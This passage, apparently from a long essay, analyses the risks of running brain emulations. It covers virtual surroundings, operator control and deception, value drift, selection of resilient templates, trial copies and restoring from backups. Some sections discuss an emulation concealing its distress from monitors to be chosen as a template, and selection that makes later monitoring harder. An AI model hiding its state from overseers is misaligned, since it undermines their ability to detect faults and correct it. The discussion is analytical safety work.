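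That figure combines a 9.7% fall in the video block with a 16.1% rise in the other. Before the trial, the video block had 6.5 infractions per 1,000 prisoner-days and the other block had 5.1. During the trial, both had 5.9. The number of infractions fell from 51 to 47 in the video block and rose from 38 to 47 in the other. Nadkarni and colleagues report both changes as statistically significant, but counts this small can easily vary that much by chance.

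The trial also had no group that watched other kinds of video. The prisoners could choose what to watch, a rare freedom in solitary confinement, and they received more attention than usual. Still, of the 14 men in the video block who answered a survey, more than 80% said the videos made their time easier. The arrangement evidently helped them, though the nature footage may not have been the reason.

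Claims for virtual reality in California's prisons are harder to assess. *Virtual reality helps reentry efforts at Valley* (2024), from the state prison department (CDCR), reports that infractions fell 96% over a year, but for an arts program to which the organizers had added virtual reality. Futurism's *Take Me Away* repeats a claim that infractions in solitary confinement at Corcoran prison fell from 735 to 1, but notes that the department gave no dates for those numbers. Newsday reports that volunteers help the men work through their emotions after they use the headsets, and this help could account for much of any benefit.

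Isolated crews are a closer match to a team of emulations. *Virtual Reality and Artificial Intelligence as Psychological Countermeasures in Space* (Sharp, Kelson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of virtual reality intended for spacecraft and similar places. None was a randomized controlled trial, none tested astronauts, and only eight involved people in real or simulated confinement. Laboratory sessions with nature scenes often reduced anxiety or bad moods. But in a study of 43 people at a military base and in simulated space missions, mood did not differ significantly between scenes, although people found the natural ones more restful.

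The same review includes slightly more encouraging results for company. During simulated Mars missions with a 20-minute message delay, crew members who used a virtual world to keep in touch with family and friends felt closer to them than crew members who used ordinary methods did. Each sample had only six people, and four of the review's 19 papers come from this one project. The crew members were also in touch with real people, not simulated ones. Sharp and colleagues looked for studies of artificial companions but found none that met their criteria.

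The Navy trial by Abbott and colleagues lasted two weeks and had an untreated control group. Of 29 sailors, 23 finished: ten controls, five who used ordinary virtual reality and eight who used a version with matching scents. Users were meant to have four 15-minute sessions each. On a scale from 10 to 50, negative mood in the scented group averaged 16.4 at the start of the trial and 13.9 immediately after sessions, a large effect (Cohen's d of 1.3). But the control group had no comparable measurement, so 15 quiet minutes away from work might have improved mood as much. Over the two weeks, neither mood nor stress differed significantly between the groups.

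A brief improvement in mood is of limited use to someone who will live in a place for decades. *VR as a "Drop-In" Well-being Tool for Knowledge Workers* (2025) notes that the novelty of virtual reality well-being tools often wears off. Researchers also don't know what to put in the scenes. Thoolen, Watson and colleagues (2025) studied individual tastes in *Virtual reality-based sensory stimulation preferences at Amundsen-Scott South Pole station in Antarctica* because it was unclear which aspects of virtual reality would help most.

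### How an emulation's surroundings differ from a headset

Direct input to a simulated brain would avoid many of a headset's faults. A headset is heavy, blocks air from the face, shows a narrow picture at a fixed focal distance, and can cause motion sickness. An emulation could see the whole scene at full sharpness, with a sense of balance that matched what it saw. It would probably also find the virtual world more convincing than Biener's volunteers did, who rated their feeling of being present in it at about 3 out of 6.

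In other ways, the trials may overstate the benefits of virtual surroundings. Every volunteer could take the headset off, but an emulation could not. The office workers had their evenings and their families, and even the prisoners and sailors ate real food and dealt with real people. The trials offer some evidence that virtual scenery gives short-term relief, but no evidence that it can keep a mind healthy for years.

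### Who controls the surroundings

Like a prison governor, the operator of a virtual world can decide what its inhabitants see and do, but the operator can also change the sky. Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* warns that the operator could have "almost unlimited control" over an inhabitant, and that whoever sets up a virtual environment could influence the community in it for a very long time.

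The operator can use this control to mislead an emulation without touching its brain, because its news, letters and instrument readings all pass through the operator's software. An emulated engineer deceived into believing that its country was under attack might help build a weapon for decent reasons. Nobody could rely on its work, even though its values had not changed.

The operator can also make good weather, friendly company and success follow some of the emulation's choices and not others. Over subjective decades, these rewards might change what the emulation wants, much as people's tastes and habits adapt to what they are rewarded for.

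This could happen without any bad intentions. Suppose an operator tries to keep an emulated guard well by installing software that adjusts its surroundings to improve its mood. *VR as a "Drop-In" Well-being Tool for Knowledge Workers* describes existing virtual reality that adapts to its users' emotions, and with an emulation the software could read signs of mood directly from the simulated brain. Reports of accidents outside upset the guard, so the software delivers fewer of them, though every report the guard receives is true. One colleague spoils the guard's evenings by arguing about their duty to the public, so the software arranges for them to meet less often. After 20 subjective years, the software has prevented a breakdown, but it has also caused the guard's values to drift, and the guard hardly thinks about the people it is supposed to protect.

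The human trials cannot show how likely this is, because they were short and measured mood rather than values. A cautious operator might let the software adjust light, noise and working hours but not news or friendships. This would sometimes make the guard unhappy, but distress at news of an accident is a sign that it still cares.

### Giving the inhabitants information and control

In the more optimistic scenario Cold Takes describes, the law requires that digital people be fully informed about their situation and know how to contact key people. A server's owner may not significantly change digital people's surroundings without their consent, and when an inhabitant requests a change, any others it affects must agree. In the more pessimistic scenario, server owners can run whatever they like.

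Under these rules, the operator would need the guard's consent to install the mood software. The guard might well give it, because tired people often want less bad news. It could also mute the reports and avoid the argumentative colleague on its own, and become just as indifferent. Control over its surroundings would protect the guard from manipulation, which is valuable in itself, but anyone relying on its values would still want it to have some contact with the outside world that it could not switch off.

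An emulation would have difficulty checking whether the information it receives is true. Hanson expects emulations to be able to verify whom they are dealing with, presumably by something like today's digital signatures. A signature can show that nobody has altered a letter, but the emulation would have to check it on a computer whose owner could falsify the result. Hanson also expects emulations to agree to occasional simulations that they cannot tell from reality. These may be useful as tests, but an emulation that had agreed to them could never be sure that a particular piece of news was true.

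Some of the protection has to come from other people. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that the vulnerability of emulated minds is more a matter of institutional design than of individual ethics. In one possible design, the emulation would choose its home and routine, a company would run the hardware, and an independent inspector would compare the news that reached the emulation with the news outside. The company could not deceive the emulation for long without the inspector's help or negligence. If the emulation ran much faster than a human brain, the inspector would have to check far more often than once a calendar day.

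## Choosing resilient people to emulate

A good simulated body and good company would help any emulation, but operators could also choose to emulate people who need less help. Navies and polar programs already try to choose resilient crew members, but each choice fills only one post. An emulation project could run a million copies of one person, so a bad choice would do far more harm, and the project could justify spending far more on selection.

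The project would gather candidates and score each one with a predictor of resilience, such as a questionnaire, an interview or a trial of the work. Resilience here means the ability to live and work under strain for a long time without a breakdown. The project would scan the brain of the candidate with the best score, called the template, and start copies from the scan. Every copy would begin with the template's resilience.

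### How much selection can gain

The benefit depends on two numbers. Validity is the correlation between candidates' scores and their true resilience. It is 0 for a useless predictor and 1 for a perfect one. Selection intensity is how far the winning score lies above the average score, measured in standard deviations. (About two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.) If scores and resilience both follow a bell curve, then:

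expected gain = validity × selection intensity

The best score among 1,000 candidates is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. With a validity of 0.3, the expected gain in resilience is 0.3 × 3.24 = 0.97, or about one standard deviation. Someone at that level is more resilient than 83% of people, so about 170 of the 1,000 candidates would be more resilient still. The top scorer also has roughly a one-in-six chance of being less resilient than average.

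With a validity of 0.8, choosing from the same 1,000 candidates yields a gain of 2.59 standard deviations, a level that about one person in 200 reaches.

| Candidates | Selection intensity | Gain at validity 0.3 | Gain at validity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 1.23 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 2.59 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.46 | 3.89 |

Using the better predictor to choose from ten people gains more resilience than using the weaker one to choose from 1,000. The figures for a million candidates are the least certain, because nobody knows whether resilience follows a bell curve at such extremes.

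### How well psychologists predict resilience

The US Navy checked its psychologists' and psychiatrists' predictions against the behavior of men who spent the winter at Antarctic stations. *Adaptation to Extreme Environments* (Gunderson, 1966) summarized more than 20 of these studies. Clinicians examined the volunteers before they left, and station leaders and crewmates later rated how each man had coped. In one early expedition, psychiatrists' overall judgments correlated 0.24 with the leaders' ratings and 0.23 with the crewmates'. At the large McMurdo base, the psychiatrists' correlation was 0.26. At eight small stations in three later expeditions, the clinicians could not predict performance. Psychologists who relied on the Rorschach inkblot test did so badly that Gunderson recommended abandoning the test.

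The Navy had rejected 10% to 15% of candidates for psychiatric reasons before those later expeditions and had favored experienced men. The crews therefore differed less from one another, which makes any predictor look weaker than it would in an unscreened group.

Palinkas, Gunderson and colleagues (2000), in *Predictors of Behavior and Performance in Extreme Environments*, analyzed 657 American men who wintered in Antarctica between 1963 and 1974. Background, personality, social needs and the type of station together explained 9% to 17% of the variation in performance, a correlation of 0.30 to 0.41. Part of that is due to differences between the stations rather than the men, and a formula fitted to one group usually predicts somewhat less accurately for the next.

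Recent results are similar. Goerke, Marggraf-Micheel and colleagues (2024), in *Personality matters in extremely demanding environments*, studied 68 volunteers who lay in bed for three weeks to two months with their heads tilted down to imitate weightlessness. Emotional instability correlated at about −0.3 with most of the staff's ratings of their behavior. Rose and colleagues (1994), in *Psychological Predictors of Astronaut Effectiveness*, found that five personality scales were related to astronauts' effectiveness, but they studied only 65 people.

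Selection panels may also overlook useful information. The British Antarctic Survey gave 348 applicants a set of psychological tests but hid the results from the panel that chose among them. *Psychological selection of Antarctic personnel* (Grant, Eriksen and colleagues, 2007) reports that the panel's choices hardly agreed with the tests. Station commanders later rated the winterers, and the tests helped distinguish those who adapted exceptionally well from those who adapted poorly. Women succeeded more often than men, yet the panel was less likely to choose them.

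Weybrew, Miles and Bond judged aptitude and personality tests useful for screening submariners. They thought the bigger problem was that measures of sailors' adjustment were unreliable and often irrelevant. The US Navy still screens submariners. According to Navy Medicine, the Navy began using a new test called SUBFIT in 2022 to replace one from 1987.

A validity of 0.3 is therefore a fair estimate for a stay of several months. No one has measured how well any test predicts resilience over several decades of confinement, let alone the centuries that an emulation might live. A trait that predicts good performance in one setting can also predict poor performance in another. Gunderson reports that men with many hobbies and social activities did better than average at the large Antarctic base but worse at the small stations, where they had little chance to pursue them. Tests that work for polar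 crews could therefore select the wrong people to emulate.

These studies also provide little evidence about rigidity or value drift, because a winter is too short for either to develop. Grant and colleagues found that the best-adapted winterers scored high on openness to experience. In an emulation, that trait might delay rigidity but make drift more likely.

### Trying copies in the job

Employers can often predict performance better by having applicants do a sample of the work. *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* cites an older review that found such tests had a validity of 0.54, the highest of any single method, though newer estimates are lower. An emulation could be given a work sample that lasts an entire career.

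Shulman proposes putting thousands or millions of copies through different kinds of training, using the best performers as the template for the next generation, and deleting the rest. He was writing mainly about productivity, but operators could test durability the same way, by running copies of each candidate through simulated careers and choosing the person whose copies lasted. Hanson similarly expects employers to want trainees whose results vary widely, so that they can copy the best, but prefer workers whose results vary little.

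The trials are more useful for comparing different people than for comparing copies of one person. Suppose that 90 of 100 copies of a chemist complete a 40-year career and ten break down. All 100 started from the same saved state, so the 90 lasted because of better luck, not greater initial resilience. Operators could keep a survivor in its final state, but it would be 40 years older and closer to rigidity. They can use the trial to compare the proportion of the chemist's copies that last with the proportion for someone else.

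Repeating the trial reduces the effect of luck. If one trial career has validity r, the average result of n copies has validity:

√(n × r² ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r²))

Suppose one trial career predicts no better than today's tests, with r = 0.3. Averaging the results from 18 copies of each candidate would raise the validity to 0.8. If r were 0.54, five copies would be enough. Human employers can't do this, because a person can't repeat a 40-year career. But averaging does not remove an error that all the trials share. If the simulated career leaves out the worst strain of the real job, running more copies will make the estimate more precise but won't show how the candidate would handle that strain.

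A 40-year career takes about 15 calendar days at 1,000 times human speed and eight years at five times human speed. All the copies can run at once.

The greater difficulty is that a detailed scan destroys the brain, so a project can run trials only on people who have died and been scanned. It could reduce the number of scans by combining the two methods: giving ordinary tests to 1,000 living volunteers, scanning the ten best after their deaths, and running trials on 18 copies of each. The tests would contribute a gain of about 0.8 standard deviations and the trials another 1.2, for a total of about two. Running trials on all 1,000 people would raise the gain to 2.59, but it would require 18,000 trial careers instead of 180.

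Showing that the winner is safe would take more copies. If each copy had a 1% chance of breaking down during its career, there would still be about a 5% chance that 300 copies would all finish in good health. To be reasonably sure that the risk was below 1%, a project would therefore need about 300 careers without a breakdown.

### Running copies until they break down

One moral objection is that the copies in the trials are people too, if emulations are people. If one trial career in ten ends in a breakdown, the smaller program causes 18 breakdowns and the larger one 1,800. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that acceptable AI development must avoid both creating dangerous systems and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. Testing copies until some break down reduces the risk of creating a dangerous emulation, but at the risk of mistreating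 the copies.

One reply is that the trials prevent more suffering than they cause. If a project plans to run a million copies and the trials reduce each copy's risk of a breakdown from 1% to 0.1%, they prevent 9,000 breakdowns. Many people would still think it wrong to make 18 people psychotic or severely depressed for the benefit of others, at least without their agreement.

A project could ask a template to agree to the trials in advance, knowing that it might wake up as one of the test copies. Hanson points out in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* that emulations can accept the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists. Such advance consent is better than none, but the template gives it without having experienced 30 years in the trial. Human volunteers in medical research can withdraw, and trial copies should have the same right. Operators could also end a trial at the first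 clear signs of illness and treat the copy. They would lose some information about how severe a breakdown becomes, but they hardly need it to choose a template.

With these protections, the smaller program seems defensible to anyone who accepts dangerous work by informed volunteers. The larger one is much harder to justify, because it causes 100 times as many breakdowns for a further gain of about 0.6 standard deviations.

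### Who would volunteer

Only volunteers can be selected, and people willing to have their brains destroyed and copied are unlikely to be typical. In *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) had 1,007 English-speaking adults read a story about a scientist who moves his mind into a computer, and asked whether he had acted rightly. Approval had a correlation of 0.18 with Machiavellianism (a tendency toward calculating, manipulative self-interest), 0.15 with psychopathy, and 0.26 with willingness to harm one person to save several.

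These correlations are small, and approving of a character in a story is different from volunteering. The team had also predicted that psychopathy would matter most, and turned to Machiavellianism only after that prediction did poorly. But a small correlation matters more when volunteers are rare. If only the most approving 1% of people volunteered, the same calculation used for the gain from selection would put them about half a standard deviation above average in Machiavellianism.

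A malevolent person might be very resilient, so testing for resilience alone would be dangerous. Althaus and Baumann (2020) warn in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that malevolent people with access to brain emulation could cause catastrophic harm. A project would need to screen for character separately and reject some of its most resilient candidates.

Volunteers' reasons for being emulated matter too. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) note in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* that people who fear death more are more likely to approve of mind uploading. Someone who volunteers to live forever might be badly suited to a job that involves starting and ending copies.

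Enthusiasm is not a good sign either. In Gunderson's studies of small Antarctic stations, men who expressed the strongest motivation before departure later received slightly lower ratings for emotional stability, work and likability, with correlations of about −0.2. Men did better if they had predicted that most of the crew would regret going, perhaps because they were less disappointed by what they found. Emulation might disappoint its keenest volunteers in the same way.

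### Calmness and concealment

A person can appear calm because little troubles them or because they hide what does. Goerke and colleagues included a scale that measures how readily people admit to weaknesses. Among the 68 volunteers, scores on this scale correlated at 0.54 with emotional instability, so those who looked most stable on the questionnaire also tended to admit the least. The link between instability and poor ratings remained after the team adjusted for willingness to admit weaknesses, which suggests that the questionnaire also measures some real calmness.

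Selecting strongly for calmness would increase both resilience and reluctance to admit weakness. If calmness scores correlate at 0.3 with resilience and 0.54 with this reluctance, the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates will be about one standard deviation above average in resilience and 1.75 above average in reluctance. Every copy would inherit that reluctance, which would make later monitoring harder. A copy that hides its distress may also go without help until it is seriously ill.

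The people who judge the candidates can add to the problem. In the bed-rest study, staff gave lower ratings to more empathetic participants. Goerke and colleagues suggest that sensitive participants may have demanded more of the staff. A project that relied on such ratings might choose people who were easy to look after. But a guard who is supposed to care about the public should probably not have unusually low empathy.

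Trials with copies make it harder, but not impossible, for candidates to hide a serious illness. Operators can watch the software itself for signs of distress, and few people could hide such an illness for 40 years. But a copy that knows it is in a trial has a strong reason to try, because the winner will be copied a million times.

### Willingness to be deleted

Copies made for short tasks are useful only if they accept that they will be deleted. Shulman therefore expects the best candidates for emulation to be productive people who also have suitable values and beliefs about personal identity. Some people would regard the deletion of a copy as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others would accept it for a cause. Shulman imagines a soldier who would give her life a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her projects.

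Such people may not be hard to find. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies.

However, a project that selects people for this attitude also copies whatever values come with it. Someone who is untroubled by their own deletion may also be untroubled by other people's. Shulman gives an example in which two powers have weapons of mass destruction, and a first strike would destroy the enemy but provoke retaliation that kills 90% of the attacker's population. He says that a society of copies that accept deletion as routine would find this no worse than everyday life, so it might be much more willing to attack than ordinary people would be. No one has tested whether people who would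 accept their own deletion are more willing to sacrifice others, but a project should find out before it makes many copies of one of them.

Hanson thinks much milder selection would be enough. In the Overcoming Bias post, he argues that emulations need only be willing to accept a contract under which their lives end when they can no longer pay for them. They don't need to be devoted to a group of copies. He adds that evolution has already adapted human minds to loyal teamwork, so pushing them further might weaken something else, such as mental agility. Mild selection seems wiser for a project that wants trustworthy workers. It would also leave more candidates to choose from, so the project could select more strongly for resilience.

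### The traits Hanson expects

If nobody plans which people to emulate, competition will determine the selection. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of the 1,000 or so most productive people, who would be about as exceptional as today's Olympic gold medalists and heads of state. He predicts that the people copied would tend to be smart, conscientious, agreeable, extraverted, mindful, gritty and emotionally stable. They would also tend to be religious, married and early risers.

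The Antarctic evidence supports only part of this list. Palinkas and colleagues found that emotionally stable men did better, but so did men who were less extraverted and less conscientious, and who wanted less affection from others. The setting may explain the difference. Hanson describes competition for work in crowded virtual cities, while the Antarctic crews spent months in small groups with few outlets for ambition. An emulated guard in a remote laboratory might resemble the Antarctic men more closely. Resilience also differs from productivity, and a market would select for resilience only as far as it was profitable.

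The economist Bryan Caplan criticized Hanson's account of emulations in a 2016 review for Econlib. Caplan argues that employers who can copy anyone would choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. Hanson often reasons from how people usually behave, which Caplan thinks is unreliable when selection is so extreme. Caplan also concludes that emulations would be too docile to threaten humanity.

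People somewhat like this do exist. *Personality Characteristics of Successful Navy Submarine Personnel* (Johnson, Lall and Moes, 1996) reports that 100 successful submariners who took a personality questionnaire were typically detached, proper and workaholic. By the questionnaire's criteria, 37% had a personality disorder, most often antisocial, obsessive-compulsive or avoidant. These results are not clinical diagnoses, and the men were good at their jobs. Still, the result suggests that the people who cope best with confinement may differ in important ways from the prisoners and office workers in other studies.

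Caplan's last conclusion is less convincing. Docile workers are safe only while the right people give the orders. A docile guard might open the laboratory for anyone who gained control of the server it runs on, and a million copies would do the same.

### When identical copies fail together

Suppose a project needs 1,000 workers. It can hire 1,000 different people, each with an independent 1% risk of breaking down, or 1,000 copies of one person who has a 1% chance of carrying a hidden weakness that would make every copy break down. The expected number of breakdowns is ten in both cases.

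Among the different people, usually between about four and 16 will break down. The chance that all 1,000 do is one in 10 to the power of 2,000. Among the copies, there is a 99% chance that nobody breaks down and a 1% chance that everyone does, perhaps in the same subjective year. Real copies would fall between these two extremes, because their experiences would differ.

Whether copies of one person or emulations of different people are safer depends on the job. If the work can continue after a few workers break down, different people are much safer, because healthy colleagues can replace them. But if any one worker could cause a disaster alone, copies are safer. At least one of the 1,000 different people is almost certain to break down, while there is a 99% chance that none of the copies will. Changing the job so that no one can cause a disaster alone would be better still, for instance by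 requiring two guards to open a dangerous store. The two guards should then be different people, since copies could share the same weakness.

A project could also use several templates. With ten templates and 100 copies of each, the chance that at least half the workforce breaks down falls from 1% to about one in 40 million, provided that the templates' weaknesses are independent. However, the ten best of 1,000 candidates are, on average, less resilient than the single best. This difference shrinks as the predictor's validity falls, from nearly half a standard deviation of resilience at a validity of 0.8 to less than a fifth of a standard deviation at 0.3.

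## How restoring from backups works, and what it erases

Even an emulation of a well-chosen person may deteriorate. If its operators have kept a backup from when it was well, they can stop the emulation and restart it from that backup. A psychiatrist can treat a patient with severe depression but cannot return the patient's brain to its state before the illness. Restoring an emulation also erases everything it has learned since the backup was made.

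To make a backup, operators pause the emulation, copy every number that describes its condition, and then let it continue. These numbers include the strength of each connection between neurons, which neurons are about to fire, and the hormone levels in its simulated body. To restore the emulation, operators stop the running version and load the stored numbers in its place. The emulation resumes in the middle of whatever thought it was having when the backup was made. The brain and body have to come from the same moment, since a rested brain loaded into a body with several days' sleep pressure would feel exhausted at once. Restoring changes nothing outside the saved state, so colleagues still remember conversations they had with the emulation after the backup, but the emulation does not.

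Hanson thinks that emulations could afford at least one backup every five subjective minutes. A 40-year career would produce 4.2 million of them, but operators would not need to keep them all. Keeping five-minute backups for the last day, daily ones for the last month and monthly ones for the whole career would leave about 800.

### Schedules, alarms and short-task copies

Operators could restore an emulation on a schedule, whether or not anything seems wrong. For example, they might let a guard work for a subjective month, reload its starting state, and repeat. At a speed factor of 1,000, a subjective month lasts 44 calendar minutes, so software would have to do the reloading. The guard would never be more than a subjective month away from the state its operators had tested, but it would also never have more than a month's experience of the job.

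Restoring only after an alarm erases much less. The guard works until a test or an inspector finds signs of deterioration, and the operators then load the latest backup that seems healthy. A guard that stays well for 20 years keeps 20 years of experience. But if the checks miss the signs, a sick guard stays at work, and a false alarm erases whatever a healthy guard has learned since the backup.

Shulman proposes saving an emulation's state regularly to find when it works best, which is when it is rested, alert and not yet bored. Operators would start a copy from that state for each short job and delete the copy afterward. If a job needed preparation, one copy would learn the material first, and operators would then start further copies from its saved state. Shulman estimates that this might multiply productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. Staffing one post around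 the clock with copies that each run for an hour would take nearly 8,800 copies per subjective year.

The same practice would limit value drift, because each copy would end before experience could change it much. Shulman imagines staffing armies, bureaucracies and police forces this way. Rival countries could also use such copies to check each other's compliance with a treaty. A country could safely let the inspectors in, because they would regularly return to a saved version and forget any secrets they had seen. Hanson similarly expects police to use short-task copies that study private information and report only violations of the law.

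Hanson expects short-task copies to do most of the work in an economy of emulations and to cut costs by a factor of two or three. Simple arithmetic gives a similar range, since an emulation that works 12 hours of each subjective day spends half its running time on rest and leisure, and one that works eight hours spends two-thirds. A copy that starts rested and ends before it tires avoids that downtime, but it also gives up the chance to learn from the task.

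Hanson's main criticism of Shulman's proposal, in the Overcoming Bias post, is about this lost learning. Workers who stay in a job adapt to it. If 100 emulations adapt to 100 different jobs, operators may have no easy way to merge what the emulations learned into a single mind. A project that allowed only short-lived copies of one central emulation would therefore have to use a generalist for every job, which might be much worse at each than a specialist. Hanson thinks innovation would suffer badly.

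### Restarting software before it fails

Software engineers often restart programs that are still working, because many programs deteriorate as they run. Castelli and colleagues (2001) list typical causes, including memory a program claims and never releases, files it leaves locked, corrupted data, and rounding errors that build up. Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995), in *Software rejuvenation*, proposed stopping such a program in an orderly way and immediately restarting it in a clean internal state, much like rebooting a computer. They preferred to do this when few people were using the program.

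In *Minimizing Completion Time of a Program by Checkpointing and Rejuvenation*, Garg, Huang and colleagues combined this with checkpoints, which are saved copies of a program's working state. If a long calculation crashes, engineers can resume it from the last checkpoint instead of the beginning. They also restart the program on purpose just after it saves a checkpoint. No work is lost, because the checkpoint contains the calculation. Resuming from it doesn't bring back the deterioration, which is in the surrounding operating system and isn't saved in the checkpoint.

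A backup of an emulation made at the end of a month would contain both the learning and the damage from that month, since both consist largely of changed connections between neurons. Rigidity may even result directly from learning; Hanson attributes it to the way brains adapt to particular environments. Operators who want to remove the damage therefore have to restore an older backup and lose the learning too.

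The nearest equivalent to Garg's method might be to reset only the stress hormones and sleep pressure in the simulated body, without changing the brain. This might relieve exhaustion, but it would not remove a delusion or reverse a change in loyalty.

### When restoring lowers the risk

Garg and colleagues also calculated when a planned restart is worthwhile. If a program's risk of failure per hour is constant, a restart only interrupts the program, because one that has run for a week is no more likely to fail in the next hour than one that has just started. If the risk rises with running time, a restart can help, and it helps more when failures cluster around a particular running time.

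The same reasoning applies to an emulation's risk of breakdown. Cumulative hazard, written H(t), is the total risk that has built up after t subjective years. The chance of at least one breakdown by then is:

1 − e^(−H(t))

Suppose an emulation's cumulative hazard of breaking down after t years of continuous running is H(t) = (t/10)². It has a 1% chance of breaking down in its first year. If it is still well after nine years, it has a 17% chance of breaking down in its tenth. Over the full ten years, H is 1 and the chance of a breakdown is about 63%.

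If operators reload the starting state every month, each month adds a hazard of (1/120)², and 120 months add up to 120 × (1/120)² = 1/120. The chance of a breakdown over the ten years falls to about 0.8%.

If the risk is constant instead, with H(t) = t/10, each month adds 1/120 and the total is still 1, so restoring makes no difference. If the risk is highest at the start and then falls, restoring does harm because it keeps returning the emulation to its most dangerous period. The last column of the table shows this for H(t) = √(t/10).

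| How often operators restore | Breakdown within ten years, rising risk | Constant risk | Falling risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Every year | 9.5% | 63% | 96% |
| Every month | 0.8% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

Nobody knows which of these curves an emulation would follow. Exhaustion and loneliness would probably make the risk rise over time. The shock of waking in an unfamiliar body could make the risk start high and then fall, unless operators saved the starting state after the emulation had settled in. Running trial copies could help show which curve applies, because breakdowns would cluster late if the risk rises, cluster early if it falls, and occur at a steady rate if it stays constant.

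The calculation also assumes that the risk depends only on the time since the last restore. This is true when operators restore a guard to a fixed state on a schedule, but not when they restore it after an alarm. If a guard breaks down near the end of its ninth year and operators load the previous day's backup, the guard resumes with almost nine years of strain. Under the rising curve, it again has about a 17% chance of breaking down within a year, so the backup limits the damage from the first breakdown but doesn't make another less likely.

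### Faults that survive a restore

A fault that develops slowly may already be in the backup. Suppose an emulated chemist starts to become paranoid in March, but its operators don't notice until September. Every backup from those six months contains some of the paranoia, so the operators must discard at least six months of work to remove it. Backing up every five minutes would mean losing almost nothing after a sudden collapse, but it doesn't help with a fault that takes half a year to notice. Value drift is even harder to reverse, because it may have no clear starting date.

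Operators with monthly backups could look for the last healthy one by starting a copy from the middle of the series and testing it. If the copy was healthy, they would repeat the test with a later backup, and if not, with an earlier one. Nine tests would be enough to search the 480 backups from a 40-year career. However, this works only if the test can detect the fault early, which the operators failed to do in ordinary use. They might have to run each copy for some months, in better conditions than before, to see whether it became ill anyway. If even the oldest backup led to illness, the weakness was probably in the template, and restoring any backup would bring it back.

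An emulation restored from a healthy backup can also deteriorate again for the same reason. *A comprehensive model for software rejuvenation* distinguishes transient faults from deterministic ones, which need different treatment. A transient fault depends on passing conditions, such as two processes competing for the same file, and often disappears when the program runs again. A deterministic fault returns whenever the program receives the same input. If an emulated chemist became paranoid because its operators visited only once every two years and nine months, restoring it would probably lead to the same paranoia unless the operators also visited more often.

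The restored chemist would not remember having been ill, either. A person who has recovered from psychosis may recognize the early signs the next time and ask for help. Restoring removes that experience along with the illness, so someone else has to watch for the signs.

### People who cannot form new memories

People with severe amnesia are a rough human comparison for a mind that keeps losing its recent memories. The best known is Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. In 1953, the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from both sides of Molaison's brain, including much of the hippocampus, to treat severe epilepsy. The operation reduced the seizures, and Molaison lived for another 55 years. But *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* reports that he could afterward hold new information for only about 30 seconds and could no longer turn it into lasting memories.

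The operation did not impair his personality or general knowledge, according to *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory*, although he could not recognize the hospital staff or find his way to the bathroom. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives his IQ as 116 at age 44 and 112 at 71 or 72.

H.M. could still learn some things. He learned the layout of his house by walking from room to room each day. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror, and he improved over three days without remembering that he had done it before. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out that although he kept the skill, he received spoken instructions every time because he needed to be told what the task was.

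This limited the work he could do. At a rehabilitation center, he mounted cigarette lighters on cardboard displays, a job in which he finished each piece before starting the next. Research is much harder. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* describes a PhD student whose hippocampus was damaged on both sides by an illness. His verbal IQ was 116 and his language and reasoning tested as normal, but his memory problems forced him to abandon his degree.

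Amnesia does not guarantee a stable character. *Memory as Social Glue* describes K.C., whose motorcycle accident left him unable to form new memories of events. His intellect survived, but he changed from an outgoing thrill-seeker into a reserved and tranquil man. His injuries were much more widespread than H.M.'s, so the change may have had nothing to do with his memory loss.

An emulation restored to the same state every month would be better off than these patients in one respect, because it would remember everything since its last restore. It would also be more stable. H.M. kept acquiring habits and skills, and his brain aged, whereas a restore would undo all such changes. But H.M.'s case is weak evidence that an emulation's values would hold steady between restores, because he had no power over anyone and little occasion to change his loyalties.

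An emulation without lasting plasticity might resemble H.M. even if nobody ever restored it. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of a plan to emulate humans before 2040, attributes this comparison to davidad, the researcher who proposed the plan. One commenter doubted that such an emulation could do even a single sustained piece of thinking, which may itself require connections to change. It might manage only what the template could already do without much thought. If no connections changed at all, it would be worse off than H.M., who could still learn to trace a star. It would have learned so little that restoring it from a backup would erase almost nothing.

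### Handing over work in writing

The obvious remedy for lost learning is to have each copy leave notes for the next. Ought, a research organization, tested something similar with human programmers in late 2018. In *solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe how volunteers took ten-minute turns at mathematical programming problems. The first player saw only the problem. Each later player knew the earlier work only through a shared document of notes and the code written so far.

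The 103 volunteers spent 48 hours in total on 40 problems and solved four. That is an average of 72 minutes per problem, and one person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each, so a single programmer with the same time would probably have solved many more. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient. They did not run a proper comparison, and the players were spread across so many problems that only 25 reached a sixth player.

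The longest relay failed. Its 41 players made substantial progress but missed a mistake in one line of code. None of them had time to understand both the problem and the whole program. Another problem counted as unsolved even though the players' answer was off by only about one part in 100 million.

One player recalled opening some problems to find ten pages of notes and no clear next step. Reading them all could take the full ten minutes. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a small, self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players also began labeling their notes so that others could tell what to skip, and some spent their turns tidying up instead of working on the problem.

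Ought also tried dividing work into separate questions so that people could answer one part without seeing the rest. Its *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) describes seven one-hour sessions in which groups of seven to ten people mostly worked together on reading comprehension questions from a college entrance exam. Ought called the sessions exploratory and did not intend them as strong evidence for or against the method.

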